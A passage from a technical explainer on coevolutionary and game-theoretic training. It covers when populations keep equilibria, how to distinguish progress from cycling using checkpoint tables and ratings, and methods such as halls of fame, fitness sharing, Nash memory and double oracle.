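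However, the penalty also moves the resting point away from the true equilibrium. With τ = 0.2 and the reference at (1, 0), play settles at about (0.04, 0.19), which is 0.20 from the equilibrium. A stronger penalty would leave it further away. Players can remove the error by letting play settle, making the resting point the new reference and repeating the process. In this game, each repetition brings them about five times closer to the equilibrium. Developers often train language models with a penalty towards a reference model too, but those models aren't playing a game this simple, and if their training settles, that doesn't show that the resting point is an equilibrium of the game without the penalty.

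### Keeping an equilibrium once a population has found it

Fictitious play and multiplicative weights have to consider every possible strategy in each round. If strategies are strings of 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰. Coevolutionary algorithms can search such large spaces because they store only a population of strategies, but mutation can destroy an equilibrium strategy soon after it appears.

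Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, worked out when this happens. They consider two populations of λ individuals each. Every generation consists entirely of mutated copies of selected parents, with no crossover or archive. If 60% of one population and 50% of the other play their equilibrium strategies, 30% of all possible pairs are at the equilibrium. The algorithm is stable at a share γ if, once that share of pairs is at the equilibrium, the chance of falling to γ or below within e^(δλ) generations is at most e^(−δλ), for some constant δ > 0 independent of λ. The expected lifetime of the solution therefore grows exponentially with the population size.

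Stability depends on *q*, the probability that mutation leaves both members of a pair unchanged. If *q* is less than γ, no selection rule can produce stability, because even a rule that picked only equilibrium pairs as parents would leave too few offspring at the equilibrium. Benford and Lehre proved this limit for games with a single solution, sufficiently long bit strings, and mutation that treats all positions alike.

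The positive results require a strict equilibrium, one in which a player who deviates alone earns strictly less. One algorithm covered by these results draws two pairs at random. It keeps the first pair unless replacing either member with its counterpart from the second pair would give that side a higher payoff, in which case it keeps the second. If a share *s* of each population plays the only strict equilibrium, this rule selects an equilibrium strategy with probability at least 3*s*² − 2*s*³. At *s* = 0.75, that is 84%, so mutation can change about 11% of the equilibrium copies in each population before the share starts to fall. This is the most mutation the general guarantee allows for any *s*, and it corresponds to *q* ≈ 0.79. If every bit of an *n*-bit string flips with probability χ/*n*, then χ, the average number of flipped bits per child, has to stay below about 0.12.

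At *s* = 0.5, the guaranteed probability is also 0.5, so selection may not increase the share. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a single individual that has just found the equilibrium. Benford and Lehre call this gap perhaps the most important open problem.

Stronger selection allows more mutation without losing stability. In another algorithm, ten candidates each face the same ten opponents, and the candidate whose worst result is best becomes a parent. Under this algorithm, strict equilibria of zero-sum games are stable at a share of 10% as long as *q* is above 0.24, which allows an average of about 0.72 flipped bits per child. But selecting one pair of parents takes 200 games instead of three.

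Experiments on three games with known equilibria agreed with these limits. Each run used 400,000 payoff evaluations on a population of 10,000, which allows at most 40 generations. That is long enough to see whether the equilibrium share starts to fall, but it gives little evidence about exponentially long survival.

The strictness condition rules out rock-paper-scissors, because a player loses nothing by deviating alone from the equilibrium mixture. This is true even if each individual in the population encodes a complete mixed strategy. The theorems apply to games with a fixed best answer that a population might lose through mutation, so they don't contradict the results on endless cycling, which concern interior equilibria.

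### Which opponents make the search fast

A companion paper by Benford and Lehre (2025), *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution*, studies how long it takes to find an optimal strategy. The game has *n* rounds. In each round, the challenger poses one of two questions, and the players swap roles if the responder answers wrongly. Whoever is the responder after the last round wins, so a perfect strategy includes the right answers to all 2*n* questions, although a single game tests only *n* of them.

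The algorithm stores a probability for every choice. It repeatedly draws two strategies, plays them against each other and copies the winner, then sets each probability to how often that choice appears among the winners. An added rule pushes the probabilities of choices that are still undecided back towards 50:50. Benford and Lehre proved that, with suitable settings, the algorithm finds a perfect strategy with high probability after on the order of *n*² log³ *n* games. The best earlier bound was *n*⁵ log² *n*.

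Learning starts with the last round and works backwards, and it requires opponents that are both strong and varied. Once nearly all players answer the later questions correctly, a player who gets an earlier one wrong won't recover the lost advantage and so loses the game. The opponents also have to keep asking both questions, or players could forget one of the answers without being punished.

Uniformly random opponents are as varied as possible but not strong. Suppose a player makes a single mistake with 50 rounds to go and plays perfectly afterwards. A random opponent benefits only by answering all 50 remaining questions correctly, which happens with probability of about 1 in 10¹⁵. Games against random opponents therefore almost never reveal the mistake, an extreme form of the fading signal in the Othello experiments. Benford and Lehre proved that every evolutionary algorithm that judges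 strategies only by games against uniformly random opponents needs exponential time on some version of this game with relabeled answers. With 400 rounds, its chance of success within 2⁵⁰ games is at most 2⁻⁵⁰.

The proof of the fast result applies only to this one game and requires a population of more than 100 billion times *n* log *n*. The experiments used between 100 and 10,000 individuals, but they support the general idea. The added rule for undecided choices reduced the average number of games needed from 106,000 to 55,300 in this game, and it also helped in five others, including tic-tac-toe.

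Population size also matters. *Towards Runtime Analysis of Population-Based Co-evolutionary Algorithms* (Lehre and Lin, 2025) studies a game called DIAGONAL, which models designs and the test cases they have to pass. Both are strings of *n* bits, and a design passes if it has at least as many ones as the test. The optimum is all ones for both. The game is nearly the same as Watson and Pollack's contest in which the higher number wins, and it contains no strategic loops.

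Even so, Lehre and Lin proved that algorithms that keep only one design and one test case need exponential time with overwhelming probability, whether mutation flips exactly one bit or an average of at most one bit per string. The only feedback is pass or fail, so designs with 90 and 80 ones score the same against a test with 70. Selection often can't separate such designs, and near the optimum most mutations remove ones.

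A population can make finer distinctions, because its members face tests of varying difficulty. Lehre and Lin proved that the algorithm that compares two random pairs finds the optimum in on the order of λ*n*(λ² + *n*²) games if the mutation rate is low and the population size λ is at least a constant times log *n*. The theorem also assumes that every string starts with exactly *n*/2 ones and that a constant fraction of the test cases stays at the current level of difficulty. It is not known whether the result holds without the assumption about test difficulty.

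In experiments with an average of 0.3 flipped bits per string, the algorithm needed an average of about 120,000 games for 100 bits and 2.7 million for 1,000 bits. It became inefficient when the average number of flipped bits rose above 0.5. The impossibility theorems cover only a single pair, and the evidence against high mutation rates is experimental, so Lehre and Lin overstate their results when they describe them as proof that large populations and low mutation rates are necessary.

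Coevolution can also lose the optimum of DIAGONAL after finding it. A design of all ones passes every test, so the test cases can drift towards easier ones, as in Cartlidge's sorting-network example. The optimum isn't strict for the test cases, so the stability guarantees don't apply.

### When selection removes cycles

Intransitivity can also decrease during training. Cebra and Strang (2024) proved in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* that, under certain conditions, a population of increasingly similar players approaches a perfect ranking. Each player has a list of numerical traits, and the payoff must be a smooth function of both players' traits. Over a small enough region, any smooth function is nearly linear, and a linear payoff is the difference between two ratings. If the spread of traits shrinks to a tenth, typical rating differences shrink to about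 a tenth, but the part of the payoff that can create cycles shrinks to about a hundredth.

Selection can produce this similarity, since successful players multiply and the others disappear. But the theorem also requires that a small change in traits gives an advantage at the point where the population gathers. No small change gives an advantage at an interior equilibrium, so the rating differences also shrink to about a hundredth and no longer outweigh the cyclic part. Cycles can then survive if players have more than one trait. In Cebra and Strang's simplest model, which has no mutation, selection leads the population to such an equilibrium, and the cyclic part remains a constant fraction of the whole.

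Smoothness matters just as much. Funes and Pujals's game compares two strategies on whichever of their two numbers is closer, so it isn't smooth: a tiny change in a strategy can switch the comparison from one number to the other. The loop from (7, 6) to (4, 7) to (5, 5) and back remains even if the three strategies are moved a thousand times closer together.

Where the theorem does apply, the cycles disappear only among the players in the population. The game hasn't changed, so a very different opponent may still beat the top-ranked player while losing to players ranked far below it.

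## How to tell progress from cycling

A developer in the middle of a training run needs to know whether that run is making progress, but the theorems only describe simple algorithms in the long run. The win rate in training doesn't show this either. A player that meets copies of itself wins half its games whether it is improving, cycling or standing still. With two populations the win rate can change, but a fall in the attackers' success rate could mean either that the defenders have improved or that the attackers have got worse. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call graphs of such scores over time "effectively meaningless", because each generation faces different opponents. To measure progress, developers can test players from different stages of training against the same opponents.

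### Local, historical and global progress

Thomas Miconi's *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"* (2009) distinguishes three kinds of progress. Local progress means doing better than one's predecessors against current opponents. Historical progress means doing better against opponents from earlier in the run, and global progress against all possible opponents. These definitions still need a solution concept to specify what "better" means, such as the best average or the best worst case.

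Selection directly produces only local progress, which can reduce historical progress. In weighted rock-paper-scissors, suppose the opponents have played rock and then paper. Switching from paper to scissors raises the score against the current opponent from 0 to 1, but it lowers the average score against the two opponents so far from 0.5 to −0.5.

Historical progress doesn't guarantee global progress either. As Miconi and Channon recount in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, Nolfi and Floreano evolved some of their robots against an archive of champions from all earlier generations. These robots became better at beating their own ancestors, but in the more complex set-ups they tended to lose to robots evolved without the archive.

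No one can measure global progress directly in a large game, so a developer has to combine several partial tests:

1. Save checkpoints (frozen copies of the players) at regular intervals, on both sides if there are two.
2. Play every checkpoint against every other.
3. Look for steady improvement or repetition in the table of results.
4. Test the players against opponents from independent training runs.
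5. Freeze the player and train a new adversary to beat it.

### Two runs that look the same from inside

The tables below show the row player's win rates, in percent, for two invented runs with six checkpoints each. The first run makes steady progress.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 31 | 23 | 16 | 12 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 31 | 23 | 16 |
| 3 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 31 | 23 |
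| 4 | 77 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 31 |
| 5 | 84 | 77 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| 6 | 88 | 84 | 77 | 69 | 60 | 50 |

The second run cycles through three strategies.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| 4 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| 5 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| 6 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 50 |

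In both runs, every checkpoint wins 60% of its games against the previous one, so a developer who played only those matches couldn't tell the runs apart. The columns show the difference because each keeps the opponent fixed. Every column in the first table rises from top to bottom, while the columns in the second go up and down, and row 4 is the same as row 1. Matching results against every other checkpoint suggest that two checkpoints play alike, which a 50% result between them doesn't show on its own.

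The upper right half of the table shows results against opponents from later in the run. In the first table, checkpoint 2 wins 16% of its games against checkpoint 6, and checkpoint 3 wins 23%. Neither trained against checkpoint 6, so the improvement is a first hint of global progress.

Real tables are noisier. With 100 games per match-up, the standard error near 50% is 5 points, so a single entry of 60 is weak evidence. Together, the five entries just below the diagonal cover 500 games, which lowers the standard error to about 2 points.

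Checkpoint spacing matters too. If the developer of the second run had saved only checkpoints 1 and 4, every entry would be 50, and the cycle would look like stagnation.

### From neat bands to tartan

Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced this kind of comparison for two populations in 1995. Their plots of "current individual versus ancestral opponents", or CIAO plots, show how the best individual of each generation does against the best opponents from that generation and all earlier ones. Darker cells mark bigger wins. They expected steady progress to produce smooth shading, and cycling to produce diagonal bands like the repeating diagonals in the second table.

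Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 published plots, none of which had regular bands. Eight showed progress, four were nearly uniform and ten had an irregular "tartan" pattern of blocks and stripes.

To find out what a tartan pattern means, they evolved two populations to play rock-paper-scissors. When each player was a set of three probabilities, the populations completed a cycle in about 45 generations, and image processing brought out clear bands in the plot. They then used small programs whose moves depended on the opponent's previous ones. Mutations often either left a program's play unchanged or changed it completely, so the cycles became irregular and the plot became tartan. But the plot was also tartan when they turned selection off and let the programs change at random.

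A tartan plot therefore can't distinguish irregular cycling from drift. Cartlidge and Bullock separated them by recording when the best player in one population mostly played rock and when the best player in the other mostly played paper. In the cycling run, paper in the second population always followed rock in the first, whereas in the random run the two populations changed independently. If a game's strategies are harder to identify, a developer can check for local progress, which cycling requires and pure drift doesn't produce.

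A master tournament, introduced by Nolfi and Floreano, plays the champions of all generations against each other. For two populations and 500 generations, that is 250,000 match-ups. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon used only every tenth champion, reducing the number to 2,500. They argue that this loses only short-term detail, though it could also hide a short cycle.

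Their creatures were built from simulated blocks and competed to get close to a cube. In one run, the second population had a champion around generation 110 that could beat every champion sampled from the first population, including later ones. A successor replaced it by doing even better against the current opponent. The first population then evolved a counter-strategy that beat the successor but would have lost to the older champion. The table showed this as a row of wins followed by a block of defeats.

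Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen's dominance tournament needs far fewer games. It starts a list with the first champion and adds a later champion only if it beats every one already listed. Cauwet and Teytaud's real coevolution uses the same acceptance rule to train players, while the tournament uses it to analyse a run. In the second table, the list would end at checkpoint 2, because checkpoint 3 loses to checkpoint 1. But it would also end there if the players had stopped improving, so a short list isn't enough to identify cycling.

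### How a rating can rise in a circle

Developers often reduce a table of results to one Elo rating per player. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that Elo remains widely used, including for language models. If two players have ratings *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that the first one wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)/400)).

After each game, the winner takes points from the loser, and a more surprising result transfers more points. A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 points, so the ratings in the first table rise by about 350 points from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 6.

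In the second table, every checkpoint averages 50%. If all pairs play equally often, Elo gives every checkpoint the same rating and predicts 50% for every match. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out this failure for ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

Equal ratings would at least warn the developer that something was wrong, but Elo can also show progress where there is none. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proved that the final ratings depend on who plays whom whenever the true results don't fit a single scale of strength. Suppose each checkpoint in the second run plays only its neighbors. Each new checkpoint then rates 70 points above the last, and these differences add up to a 350-point rise, exactly as in the run with real progress, although checkpoint 6 plays like checkpoint 3. A match between distant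 checkpoints exposes the error. Based on the ratings, checkpoint 4 should beat checkpoint 1 in 77% of games, but it wins only 50%.

Near-identical checkpoints also distort ratings. If eight checkpoints play the first strategy of the cycle and one plays each of the others, the second strategy averages 58% and the third 42%. The second looks best only because it beats the strategy with the most checkpoints.

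Splitting the payoffs into a transitive and a cyclic part shows what the ratings leave out. Balduzzi and colleagues examined three Go programs: a version of AlphaGo with only a value network (which estimates who is winning), a version with only a policy network (which suggests moves), and an older program called Zen. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60%.

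The table shows the split in percentage points above 50. Each program's rating is its average lead over all three programs, including a lead of zero over itself. The ratings are 3.3 for the value version, 10 for the policy version and −13.3 for Zen.

| Match-up | Actual lead | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | +20 | −6.7 | +26.7 |
| Policy version against Zen | +50 | +23.3 | +26.7 |
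| Zen against value version | +10 | −16.7 | +26.7 |

The cyclic part is larger than any rating difference. Balduzzi and colleagues use log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), instead of percentage points because Elo is exact when the log-odds around every trio of players sum to zero. Their Elo ratings predicted the wrong favorite in two of the three match-ups. Their multidimensional Elo, which gives each player two extra numbers, *a* and *b*, and adds *a*₁*b*₂ − *b*₁*a*₂ to the rating difference, predicted the right favorite in all three, with predictions of 72%, 98% and 55%.

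However, a cyclic part doesn't prove that there is a loop. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in 60% of games, the ranking is obvious, but the same arithmetic gives a cyclic part of 3.3 points. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, proved that Elo fails to extract the transitive part of even some simple transitive games. A developer who finds a large cyclic part should therefore check the table for three players who beat each other in a circle.

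*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports that copies of a player can still distort multidimensional Elo, despite its extra numbers, but not Nash averaging, which scores each player against an equilibrium mixture of the players in the table. In the second run, Nash averaging gives every checkpoint 50%, however many copies there are. However, it can't account for an opponent that isn't in the table.

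### Opponents from other runs

Miconi and Channon compare testing a player only within its own run to testing a model on its training data. They took four populations from two runs and played 50 champions from each against the 150 from the other three. In one population, several champions had beaten every opponent from their own run. Two of them came close to beating all 150, but others scored much lower. Another population included champions that were unbeaten in their own run, yet it did worse against outsiders than a population with no such champions.

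A cross-test extends this idea to comparing training methods. The best players from several independent runs of one method play the best opponents from several independent runs of another. Ten runs per method give 100 match-ups. Each player appears in ten of them, so the match-ups aren't independent evidence, but the result no longer depends on a single lucky run. If the aim is to compare two methods' predators, both sets should face the same prey, because otherwise a method could look good just because its opponents were weak.

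*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) played 40 champion predators against 40 champion prey from four training methods. One predator was generally effective, but one prey could defeat it by moving back and forth, which made the predator spin on the spot. A weakness like this barely lowers a player's average over 40 opponents, so the lowest result deserves as much attention as the mean.

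Independent runs can still share blind spots, especially if they use the same learning method and kind of network. Opponents produced by different methods help reveal these blind spots, as do the performance profiles from the Othello studies, which sort outside opponents by strength.

### Checking the training signal itself

The methods so far compare finished checkpoints. Edwin de Jong's objective fitness correlation instead measures whether selection favors the better players at a given point in training. It is the correlation, across the players in a generation, between their training scores and their average scores against all possible tests. At 1, the training scores rank the players correctly, and below 0, they tend to favor the worse players.

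In weighted rock-paper-scissors, the average scores of rock, paper and scissors against all three moves are +1/3, 0 and −1/3. If the current opponents all play paper, the training scores are −1, 0 and +1, and their correlation with the average scores is −1. If the opponents all play rock or all play scissors, the correlation is about +0.65. A population that cycles through the three moves therefore gets a partly useful training signal in two phases and a completely reversed one in the third.

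Yo and de Jong measured the correlation on a problem small enough that they could run every test. The players were rules for updating a row of nine cells, and each rule had to determine whether most of the cells had started as ones. There are only 512 possible starting rows, and coevolution tested 100 rules on 64 of them at a time. The correlation started high, because the first tests were a random sample, and fell as the tests evolved. In individual runs it was sometimes negative.

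Yo and de Jong compared four ways of scoring the players, and the one with the highest correlation also produced the best rules. On a second problem, checking whether a string has an odd number of ones, the correlation showed no clear pattern, so it doesn't reliably predict success in every setting.

In a larger game, a developer could replace the full set of tests with a fixed collection of outside opponents. This could help explain a plateau like the one in Pollack and Blair's backgammon experiment. A low correlation would suggest that the plateau comes from the opponents or from noisy scores, while a high one would suggest that the search is failing to find better players. But the measure is based on average scores, so it can't show whether training is improving the worst case. It is also undefined in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, because all the averages are equal.

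### Training an adversary against a frozen player

The most demanding test is to stop training the player and train a new opponent solely to beat it. This method has exposed serious weaknesses in superhuman Go programs. If the players take turns moving first in an otherwise symmetric game, the value of the game is a 50% win rate. If the adversary wins 70% of games, the player's exploitability is therefore at least 20 percentage points.

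The final score has to come from games that weren't used to pick the best adversary. Suppose 20 adversaries are all exactly as strong as the player and each plays 100 games against it. The best of them will win about 59 on average by luck alone, and a developer who reported that score would claim a weakness that doesn't exist.

The frozen player should also be the one that people will use. In fictitious play, the latest strategy keeps cycling while the mixture of past strategies improves, so an attack on the latest checkpoint would miss the improvement. If the player chooses at random, it needs new random numbers in each game, or the adversary may learn the sequence.

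Repeating the test on several checkpoints, with the same training budget each time, shows whether the player is getting harder to exploit. In the weighted game, the estimates for a run that cycles through rock, paper and scissors would be 1, 1 and 2, with no lasting improvement. But exploitability can also stay constant while a player improves. In Watson and Pollack's game, where the higher number wins, players with 10 and 99 both lose every game to a player with 100. Opponents that beat the player with 99 are harder to find, so the amount of search needed is also worth recording.

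Failing to find a successful adversary doesn't prove that none exists. An adversary that starts from scratch against a strong player may lose nearly every game at first and so have nothing to learn from, even if an opponent that had improved alongside the player could beat the player regularly.

Training the adversary against weaker checkpoints first, or starting it from an opponent that sometimes wins, can help with that problem. Running the same search on a player with a known weakness is also a useful check. If the search misses that weakness, its failure against the real player is little evidence that the real player has none. If the player goes 300 games without a loss, we can be 95% confident that it loses at most 1% of its games to that adversary, but this puts no limit on how often it would lose to a different one.

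## Methods that stabilise training

The right remedy depends on how training is failing. A player that has forgotten how to beat old opponents needs to play against them again, but adding more old opponents won't help a player that already beats them all and loses every game to the current ones. Most of the remedies keep the learning method and change the opponents, the scoring or the rule for accepting a new player.

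### Bringing back old opponents

*New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (Rosin and Belew, 1997) introduced three techniques that many later methods build on. The best known is the hall of fame, an archive of the best player from every generation. Players face a sample from this archive as well as their current opponents, so an ability that no current opponent tests still affects their scores.

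The hall of fame requires a few extra games per player and storage for one more player per generation. Recent players also make up a smaller share of the archive as training goes on. After 1,000 generations, ten opponents drawn at random from the archive have a 35% chance of including none from the latest 100 generations. Most of the pressure to improve must then come from the current opponents.

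A hall of fame alone doesn't stop cycling. Training a best response to a random draw from all past champions amounts to fictitious play, so the latest strategy may never settle. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, Shi, Xie and Li (2025) tested this on ordinary rock-paper-scissors with two populations of 100 mixed strategies, which kept cycling with or without a hall of fame. A hall of fame also contains only opponents that the run has already produced, which may be why Nolfi and Floreano's robots, trained against one, often lost to opponents from outside the run.

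### Rewarding rare wins

Rosin and Belew's second technique, competitive fitness sharing, protects players that can beat an opponent few others can. The fitness of player *i* is

*F*ᵢ = Σⱼ 1/*N*ⱼ,

where the sum covers every opponent *j* that player *i* beat, and *N*ⱼ is the number of times that opponent lost. Each beaten opponent is therefore worth one point in total, divided equally among its conquerors.

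Suppose a population of 80 rocks, 15 papers and 5 scissors plays three opponents, one for each move. Every player wins once, so counting wins gives them all the same score. With fitness sharing, each rock player gets 1/80 of a point, each paper player 1/15 and each scissors player 1/5. If players reproduce in proportion to their fitness, each move gets a third of the offspring, and scissors no longer risks dying out. This split isn't the equilibrium of the weighted game, because fitness sharing counts wins but ignores how much each is worth.

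A player can have high shared fitness without being strong. If it beats one opponent that no other player beats, it can outscore a player with many ordinary wins, even if it loses to everyone else. This is presumably why the hall of fame stores the player with the most wins in each generation instead of the one with the highest shared fitness.

Shared sampling, the third technique, picks a small but varied set of opponents. It starts with the individual that won the most contests in the previous generation, then repeatedly adds one that did well against the players the earlier picks failed to beat. In the population of 80 rocks, 15 papers and 5 scissors, a random sample of three has a 51% chance of being all rock. Shared sampling would pick one of each move if the other side also had all three. It also reduces the number of games per generation from 10,000 to 1,000 if 100 players each meet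 a sample of ten opponents instead of all 100.

Rosin and Belew tested the techniques on three-dimensional tic-tac-toe and on Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from piles. *A General Upper Bound for the Runtime of a Coevolutionary Algorithm* reports that four-pile Nim proved difficult for coevolution even though its strategies are easy to represent. In *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network*, Lubberts and Miikkulainen (2001) removed the techniques one at a time to measure what each contributes. With all three, their networks needed an average of 7 generations to beat the program GNU Go on a small board. The average rose to 12 without the hall of fame, 20 without shared sampling, and 29 without fitness sharing.

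These results support all three techniques as ways to speed up early learning. They provide little evidence about long runs, because GNU Go was weak on small boards and every version beat it quickly. A hall of fame also can't help much in the first dozen generations, when there are few past opponents to forget, so its small effect here doesn't show that it is the least useful of the three.

### Opponents that tell players apart

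An opponent that beats every player or loses to every player doesn't help selection choose between them, so coevolution researchers sometimes reward opponents for making distinctions. An opponent makes one distinction for each pair of players that get different results against it. If *k* of *m* players beat it and the rest lose, it makes *k*(*m* − *k*) distinctions. With 100 players, that is 2,500 if half of them win, 99 if only one wins, and none if they all win or all lose.

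The most successful of the four scoring methods that Yo and de Jong compared on the nine-cell majority problem used this idea. It divides the credit for each distinction by the number of opponents that make the same one, much as fitness sharing divides the credit for a win. An opponent's final score gives 30% weight to its distinction score and 70% to the share of players that fail against it, both scaled from 0 to 1. The method scores players in the corresponding way.

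The weights need care because an unbeatable opponent can outrank the one that makes the most distinctions between players. In the simpler version, which doesn't divide the credit, an opponent that beats everyone scores 0.70, while one that beats exactly half the players scores at most 0.65. The highest possible score is about 0.75, for an opponent that beats roughly four players in five.

Yo and de Jong ran each of the four methods ten times, and all learned faster per test than evolution that ran every possible test. They also reported significance levels for the differences between the methods, some below 10⁻⁶⁰, but calculated them by comparing averaged results generation by generation. Successive generations of a run resemble each other, so ten runs provide much less evidence than those levels suggest.

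Counting distinctions takes no extra games because it reuses results the algorithm already has, but it isn't enough on its own. The two-population Othello method of Jaśkowski and colleagues rewarded opponents in a similar way and came last in their first tournament. It did better once they mixed in random opponents.

### Keeping both sides in the contest

When one side wins nearly every game, a developer can change the rules to help the weaker side. Lubberts and Miikkulainen gave the weaker population extra points, added one at a time, a handicap that Go players call komi. In a robot chase, the developer can adjust the robots' speeds. Handicaps restore the training signal with almost no extra work, but the players learn a slightly different game from the one they will eventually play.

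Reduced virulence changes the scoring instead. Cartlidge and Bullock took the idea from natural parasites such as the common cold, which spreads better if its hosts stay active. In their algorithm, the parasites are the opponents that pose problems for a population of hosts, and a parasite that wins too often loses fitness. Cartlidge later used the formula

*f* = 2*x*/λ − *x*²/λ²,

where *x* is the parasite's score as a fraction of the best parasite's score in that generation. Fitness peaks at *x* = λ. With λ = 1, winning more is always better. With λ = 0.75, a parasite that wins three quarters as often as the best one has a fitness of 1, while the best one and a parasite that wins half as often both have 0.89. With λ = 0.5, the most successful parasite has a fitness of 0.

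An earlier version gave parasites the highest fitness when hosts won 25% of their contests. It worked well in the game where the string with more ones wins. Parasites with two strings stayed engaged in a representative run, and parasites with three strings, which otherwise disengaged permanently, stayed engaged in every run. The parasites also reached a higher level than when selection rewarded every win, because the hosts kept improving and gave them something to respond to.

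Reduced virulence can prevent disengagement but can't reverse it. Once all the parasites win every contest, they all have *x* = 1 and the same fitness, so selection can't favour one over another. The developer also has to choose λ, and Cartlidge expects the best value to depend on how large an advantage the parasites have. The method suits a developer who wants strong hosts, but it is a poor way to produce the strongest possible attacker because it deliberately holds the attackers back.

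### Archives with a guarantee

Besides supplying old opponents, an archive with a suitable rule for what to keep can only get better by a stated definition, even while the population cycles or forgets. Cauwet and Teytaud's real coevolution uses the simplest such rule, accepting only players that beat everything in the archive, so the archive can stop changing. In *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive*, De Jong criticizes strict acceptance conditions for this kind of stalling and proposes an archive that uses the Pareto solution concept and can accept any detectable improvement.

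MaxSolve, which de Jong introduced in 2005, aims to maximise expected utility instead. It limits the size of the archive by removing redundant opponents. On a test problem, it was more efficient than the Pareto archive over a range of settings. According to *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, Samothrakis and colleagues reduced cycling in Othello with a variation of MaxSolve, which produced considerably better players than training on random opponents did.

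The Nash memory, which Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack published in 2003, aims for the best worst-case result. It stores a mixed strategy and a reserve of strategies that the mixture doesn't currently use. Whenever the search finds a strategy that beats the mixture, the algorithm solves the game among the new strategy and all the stored ones. Strategies with a positive probability in the solution form the new mixture, and the others go into the reserve.

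Suppose the memory in the weighted game starts with rock and the search then finds paper. Paper beats rock, so the new mixture is pure paper and rock goes into the reserve. Next, the search finds scissors, which beats paper. With all three moves now in the game, the solution is the equilibrium mixture of 1/4 rock, 1/2 paper and 1/4 scissors. This mixture stays in place because no strategy beats it.

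Without room for rock in the reserve, the game would have contained only paper and scissors, its solution would have been pure scissors, and the memory would then have cycled like iterated best response. A developer who shrinks the reserve to save storage can therefore lose the benefit of the method.

Yo and de Jong point out that the guarantees for MaxSolve and the Nash memory depend on a sufficiently diverse supply of new strategies and do not limit how long progress may take. They suggest generating strategies with a fast coevolutionary algorithm and preserving the progress in an archive. The archive should match the solution concept. In the weighted game, an archive that maximizes the average result would favor rock, while the Nash memory keeps the safe mixture.

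### Solving the game among stored strategies

The Nash memory waits for the search to find something that beats its mixture. The double oracle method, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum proposed in 2003, looks for it directly. It repeats three steps:

1. Solve the game among the strategies found so far, which gives an equilibrium mixture for each player.
2. Find each player's best response to the other's mixture, considering every strategy in the full game.
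3. Add these responses to the stored strategies, and stop when neither response improves on the mixture's result.

In weighted rock-paper-scissors, both players are in the same position, so one list of strategies is enough. The method takes three rounds when it starts from rock.

| Round | Stored strategies | Equilibrium among them | Best response | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
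| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | 1/4 rock, 1/2 paper, 1/4 scissors | Any move | 0 |

The gain in the last column is the exploitability of the current mixture. It reaches zero in the third round, while fictitious play still has an exploitability of 0.07 after 225 rounds. Exploitability can rise before it falls, so a rise is not a reason to stop. For example, if the method starts from paper, the first two mixtures are pure paper and pure scissors, and exploitability rises from 1 to 2 before it falls to 0.

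The method always finishes if the game has a finite number of strategies, because every round either adds a new strategy or ends the search. When the search ends, no strategy in the full game can exploit the mixture, so the mixture is an equilibrium. The saving is largest when an equilibrium needs only a few of the available strategies. The equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors uses all three moves, so the method has to find every one.

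In 2017, Marc Lanctot and colleagues adapted the double oracle to games in which nobody can calculate a best response. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) trains a neural network against the current mixture and adds it to the list. The developer fills in the table of payoffs by playing the stored networks against each other. PSRO also covers older methods, depending on how it weights the stored strategies. Putting all the weight on the latest one gives iterated best response, equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give the double oracle. The StarCraft league later used related ideas on a much larger scale.

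Trained responses are rarely perfect, but an imperfect one is good enough if it supplies what the list was missing. Suppose the second round produces a player that chooses scissors 80% of the time and rock 20% of the time. It earns 0.6 against paper instead of the maximum of 1. Solving the game among rock, paper and this new player gives probabilities of 18.75%, 50% and 31.25%. The resulting mixture plays rock 25% of the time, paper 50% and scissors 25%, which is exactly the equilibrium.

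Deciding when to stop is harder than in the exact method. If training finds no response that beats the mixture, the mixture may be safe or the training may have failed, an ambiguity that affects any search for an adversary. The method also takes a lot of time and compute, because every new strategy needs its own training run and each run has to wait for the last one to finish. With 20 stored strategies, the payoff table has 190 pairs, which requires 190,000 games at 1,000 per pair. As with fictitious play, the developer has to release the whole mixture, not only the newest network.

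### Holding one opponent still

Shi and colleagues' Marker Gene Method keeps the opponents in a single population but fixes one of them as a reference, called the marker. Each side has a marker among its opponents. A player's fitness combines its result against that marker with its average result against a random sample of current opponents.

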